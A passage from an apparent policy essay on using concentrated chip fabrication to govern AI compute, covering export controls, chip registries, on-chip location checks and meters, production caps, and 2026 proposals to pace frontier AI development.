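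Huang argued for years that American companies should be free to compete in China. In April 2026 he said that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted by Technopolis News. He reasons that Chinese programmers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's, and Huawei can later sell the chips and software together to other countries. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it makes sense, since software is one reason customers stay with Nvidia. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the measures in the defence bill would harm the American chip industry. Beijing calls the same bills a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

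Huang's warning about exports is hard to reconcile with the figures on Huawei's output. Huawei cannot make enough accelerators for China, so it has few to sell abroad. The warning becomes more serious once SMIC has more capacity and Huawei has its own memory, perhaps around the end of the decade.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the next three or four years decide who leads in AI, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, even if China later builds its own EUV machines and no longer needs TSMC or ASML. If the advantage goes instead to whoever sells the most chips and software over the next 20 years, the United States may be using its leverage too early. Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to defend under both views than controls on chips, because they delay a Chinese rival without pushing Chinese programmers away from Nvidia.

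## What concentrated fabrication makes possible in governing AI compute

Export controls use the concentration of chipmaking against buyers in particular countries. Governments could also use this concentration to oversee every AI developer, including their own. Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to monitor, steer or limit the development of AI. The idea is older than ChatGPT. Hwang (2018) discussed hardware as a possible policy tool in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

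### The premises of the argument

Sastry and colleagues argue that a finished model is hard to control. A thief can copy it, and each copy runs on so few chips that regulators could not find every copy. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power, so governments have a better chance of stepping in before the model exists. This argument assumes that the most capable models will continue to need unusually large amounts of computing power, and the rest of it depends on four properties of that power.

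The computing power needed to train frontier models is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, in buildings that may be as large as several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Detection matters because rules would bind only honest developers if others could train frontier models in secret. It is still imperfect, since most large data centres do ordinary computing and satellite images do not show which chips are inside.

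Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. Governments cannot cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. If computing power were not excludable, a regulator could watch a dangerous project but could not withhold computing power from it.

Compute can be measured by counting chips and multiplying by their speed. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, and two countries can check each other's compliance with an agreed limit, which they could not do for the talent of their researchers.

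These controls can affect developers everywhere, even if only one or two countries impose them, because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. If a hundred companies in fifty countries made the chips, each country could still regulate the data centres on its own territory, but a few governments could not control access worldwide. Electricity is also detectable, excludable and easy to measure, but no small group of governments could ration it for the world because almost every country generates its own.

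These premises show that governments could control computing power, but not that they should. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which controls, if any, would be desirable.

### What governments could do at the fab

| Measure | Who has the most direct authority | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting output | Taiwan, the United States and South Korea, for plants on their territory | Who ends up with the chips |
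| Registering each chip | The same three at manufacture; the United States also for many resales, through its export rules | What the owner or tenant runs on it |
| Building in verification features | The United States, over the main chip designers | What a computation is for |
| Capping or slowing production | Taiwan, the United States and South Korea for plants; the Netherlands for new EUV machines | How anyone uses the chips that fabs still make |

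Each government can regulate factories on its own soil, but its existing powers over chips mostly concern exports. Taiwan and South Korea both license strategic exports, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. The Netherlands decides where ASML may export its machines but has little control over what customers make with them. US controls reach furthest because of the foreign direct product rule. None of these laws was meant to slow AI development in general, so a production cap would almost certainly need a new one.

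Counting chips would be the easiest step. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes, and Taiwan could order it to report the figure. Inspectors could check it against the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers shipped enough stacks for 450,000 accelerators and the foundry reported making 400,000, someone would have to account for the other 50,000. Sastry and colleagues, who call unregistered accelerators "ghost chips", think it would be very hard to build a secret fab near the leading edge. They also think existing fabs are unlikely to under-report, but suggest that sensors on the machines or records of material purchases could expose one that did.

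A registry would record who owns each chip after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer would give the chip an identifier, perhaps based on tiny physical variations that no one can copy, and every seller would report the new owner. A registry might have revealed sooner that dies TSMC made for Sophgo were reaching Huawei, though only if it covered bare dies as well as finished accelerators. According to a count Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips below 14 nm in 2023, which is few enough to supervise.

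The chip's designer has to add verification features, because a foundry manufactures whatever is in the design files. Governments could forbid TSMC from making accelerators without them, but it would be simpler to require them of Nvidia, Google and AMD, which are all American.

One such feature would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

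distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within one millisecond is no more than 150 kilometres away from it. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years. Another feature would count a chip's operations. One design would use about 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of those on an H100, but no one has demonstrated a working prototype. The count could show that a company had stayed below a training limit, but not whether the chip was forecasting the weather or designing a virus.

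A government could cap production directly by setting a yearly quota of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that this would raise prices and discourage companies from building fabs, while leaving the market to decide who got the chips. They also describe a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the best accelerators at market prices and release them gradually. For example, at a review every six months, the reserve might fill half of each customer's order and hold back the rest.

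A reserve would preserve the incentive to build fabs, but it would be very expensive. Buying half of what Nvidia sells would cost about $58 billion a quarter, based on its latest revenue, and the chips would lose value in storage. Renting them out for less risky work could recover part of the cost.

South Korea could slow accelerator production without Taiwan's help, because memory was about as scarce as fabrication in 2026 and South Korean companies make most HBM. But it could not bind Micron, an American company.

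### How long the opportunity lasts

Ansari reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Export controls, data-centre inspections and cloud companies' billing records can be deployed now. Chip registries and software-based location checks need more engineering but no new science. On-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches still need research. A treaty between rivals would depend most on these, because neither side could trust the other's claims.

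Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from the study's publication in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari argues that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make the world's advanced chips, and that this opportunity is narrowing.

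AI compute does depend on a few manufacturers, but there is mixed evidence that the opportunity to govern it through them is narrowing. TSMC's share of foundry revenue has risen by about ten percentage points since 2024. Chinese production is the more serious threat, but the assessments of it that Ansari cites disagree widely. One describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs, while another puts self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Reuters' sources thought it realistic that China's own EUV machine would start making chips around 2030. If it does, China could begin mass production before the on-chip mechanisms are in widespread use.

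The HHI is a poor guide to how long governments can use chip fabrication to govern AI compute. Suppose TSMC, Samsung and Intel each made a third of advanced chips. The HHI would be 3,333, but if all three followed the same rules, every chip would be covered. If TSMC had 80 per cent of the market and a Chinese foundry outside the rules had the rest, the HHI would be 6,800, but a fifth of the chips would not be covered. Governance depends on the share of chips made outside the rules, so customers who turn to Samsung or Intel as a second source do little to weaken it.

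Concentration also makes sabotage more rewarding. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. But a hidden flaw inserted at the foundry or packaging plant would affect an entire production run.

### Chips already sold

Rules for new chips don't affect those already in data centres. How quickly this problem fades depends on how fast production is growing. The table shows what share of working computing power would have a verification feature if every new accelerator had one from now on and accelerators lasted five years.

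| Years since the change | If output stays constant | If output doubles every year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% |

Fast growth solves much of the problem, but a production cap would make it worse by keeping older chips a large share of the total for longer. Governments that wanted both measures would do better to add the features to new chips first and cap production later.

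### More efficient methods

Better training methods weaken any limit on hardware. As noted earlier, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise double every year, a cap holding annual production at the first year's level would leave the stock at four times its starting size after three years, instead of eight times. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, better methods would make either stock about 23 times as effective over the same period.

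After three years, the capped world would have gained 2 doublings from hardware and 4.5 from methods. The uncapped world gains 2.5 doublings a year in total, so it would have reached the same 6.5 doublings after 6.5 ÷ 2.5 = 2.6 years. Three years of a fairly severe cap would therefore delay progress by about five months, and seven years would delay it by about 19 months. These estimates are probably too low, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

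Sastry and colleagues reply that companies with the most chips benefit from better methods too, so the most capable models should still come from a few large developers that governments can regulate. This helps if the danger comes from the most capable models, but much less if it comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, which becomes cheaper to reach each year. They acknowledge that some specialised models already need little computing power, and suggest using the time gained to build defences, such as by giving cybersecurity and biosecurity researchers more access to large computers.

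Developers may also rely less on large data centres. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier training. Distributed training would be harder to detect from power use or satellite images, but a chip registry would still show who owned the hardware.

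### Who controls the gate

A government that can see or stop other people's computing can abuse that power. It could use a registry to spy on companies, or an off-switch to shut down data centres in a country it is in a dispute with. Established AI developers could also lobby for rules that keep chips from new competitors. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote controls, since the United States would hold most of the power.

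One proposed safeguard would require several governments to consent before anyone can switch chips off, though Ansari found no detailed design for such a system. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware, add legal safeguards and review the controls regularly. Measures that could stop a reckless developer would also be the most useful to an oppressive government. The danger is much greater with off-switches and a compute reserve than with counting a foundry's output, which reveals little about any particular user.

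### Whether fabricators would cooperate

In theory, a highly profitable foundry should readily accept registration. On the assumptions used earlier, TSMC's packaging target would allow about 1.5 million accelerators a month. If registering each one cost $20, the total would be $90 million a quarter, or about 0.3 per cent of TSMC's latest operating profit.

The same foundry has more to lose from a production limit. In the earlier example, an idle part of the fab loses the owner $18,000 in revenue per wafer and saves $2,300 in materials and energy, for a net loss of $15,700. A foundry that could charge only $8,000 per wafer would lose $5,700.

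A limit can also raise profits, because scarce goods sell for more. Sastry and colleagues doubt that a limit would raise profits in this industry, since companies in a concentrated industry can already set the prices they want. But their reasoning applies poorly to TSMC if, as Nishball and colleagues believe, it charges less than it could. Suppose a cap cuts production from 100 wafers to 80. The foundry would lose $314,000, which it could recover by charging $3,925 more for each remaining wafer, a 22 per cent increase. Wafers make up 3 to 4 per cent of an accelerator's estimated price, so the increase would raise that price by less than 1 per cent.

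A cap could therefore leave TSMC unharmed while making AI developers pay much more for scarce computing power. ASML would be more likely to lose sales, because a foundry that cannot expand needs fewer machines. But TSMC would have good reason to oppose a cap that applied only in Taiwan, since Samsung and Intel could take the orders it had to refuse.

The evidence on this is thin because no government has tried to cap AI chip production. The closest case is TSMC's loss of Huawei as a customer in 2020, but other orders soon replaced Huawei's, and TSMC has never had to accept a limit on its total output. The Sophgo case also shows that a company can afford careful checks and still miss a serious diversion.

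There is better evidence, from the shortages since 2023, that TSMC's cautious investment already limits computing power. No public body chose this limit, and it applies equally whether the chips will go to safety research or to a reckless training run. It also means that a public cap could easily have no effect, as would happen if the cap were 130,000 wafers a month and TSMC had capacity for only 112,000.

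### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In 2026 the debate about slowing AI turned to "pacing", which roughly means controlling the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would mean in practice. Most pacing proposals would regulate developers but not fabricators.

| Proposal | Whom it would act on | Role of chips |
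|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Left open | None mentioned |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November | AI developers | None directly |
| Cap on research computing, November | AI developers | Auditors measure how developers use them |
| Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts | Sellers of chips and chipmaking machines | Central |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included senior executives, and more than 1,200 people had signed within a day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Those tools could include a chip registry or an on-chip meter, but the letter does not specify any.

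*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, and finally attempting to coordinate with authoritarian states. In a similar appeal published that month, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026).

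In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training or releases, but he opposes a pause. These rules would apply to developers regardless of how many chips TSMC made.

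Some rules use computing power only to decide which developers they cover. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal in June would apply to large companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. About 1,000 H200s could perform that many operations in five months at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed. A count of the millions of accelerators leaving the world's factories would not show which thousand a developer had used for such a run.

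Amodei supports action through chips, but mainly to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Of these, the Chip Security Act comes closest to a registry because it deals with tracking chips after sale. Restricting China's chips is linked to pacing only indirectly, in that American developers can slow down with less fear of losing their lead if Chinese developers have fewer chips. Other bills before Congress would regulate frontier developers directly.

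The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to slow AI progress further. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, their colleague Lifland (2026) estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Both figures come from the group's own modelling and are very uncertain, but they suggest that how developers use their chips could matter more than a moderate limit on new ones.

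A cap of this kind would leave TSMC's orders largely intact, at least at first, so fabricators would have less reason to oppose it than a production quota. The burden would fall on developers, who would have to find other uses for computing power they had already promised to pay for.

The two sides disagree about how much can be done without China. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably need an international agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy. Within one country, a regulator can send evaluators into a developer's offices. Rival states are less likely to allow that, so an international agreement would depend more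 on chip counts, inspections and eventually on-chip meters.

Even domestic pacing requires reliable records of what each company does with its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any rule short of switching the chips off would fail without such records, because a developer could do forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the full version of the group's proposal, which would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours. They accept that basic audits would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger ones could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

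A registry that tracked chips from the fab onward would make it harder for developers to under-report how many they own. Suppose a developer owns a million accelerators and is allowed to use up to 15 per cent of them for research that makes its models more capable. It declares only 900,000 and uses 135,000 of those for this research, so it appears to comply. If it secretly uses the other 100,000 for the same research, the true share is 23.5 per cent. The registry would reveal the 100,000 undeclared chips, but auditors would still have to find out how they had been used. If a developer rents its chips, the registry would list the cloud provider as the owner, so auditors would also need the provider's records.
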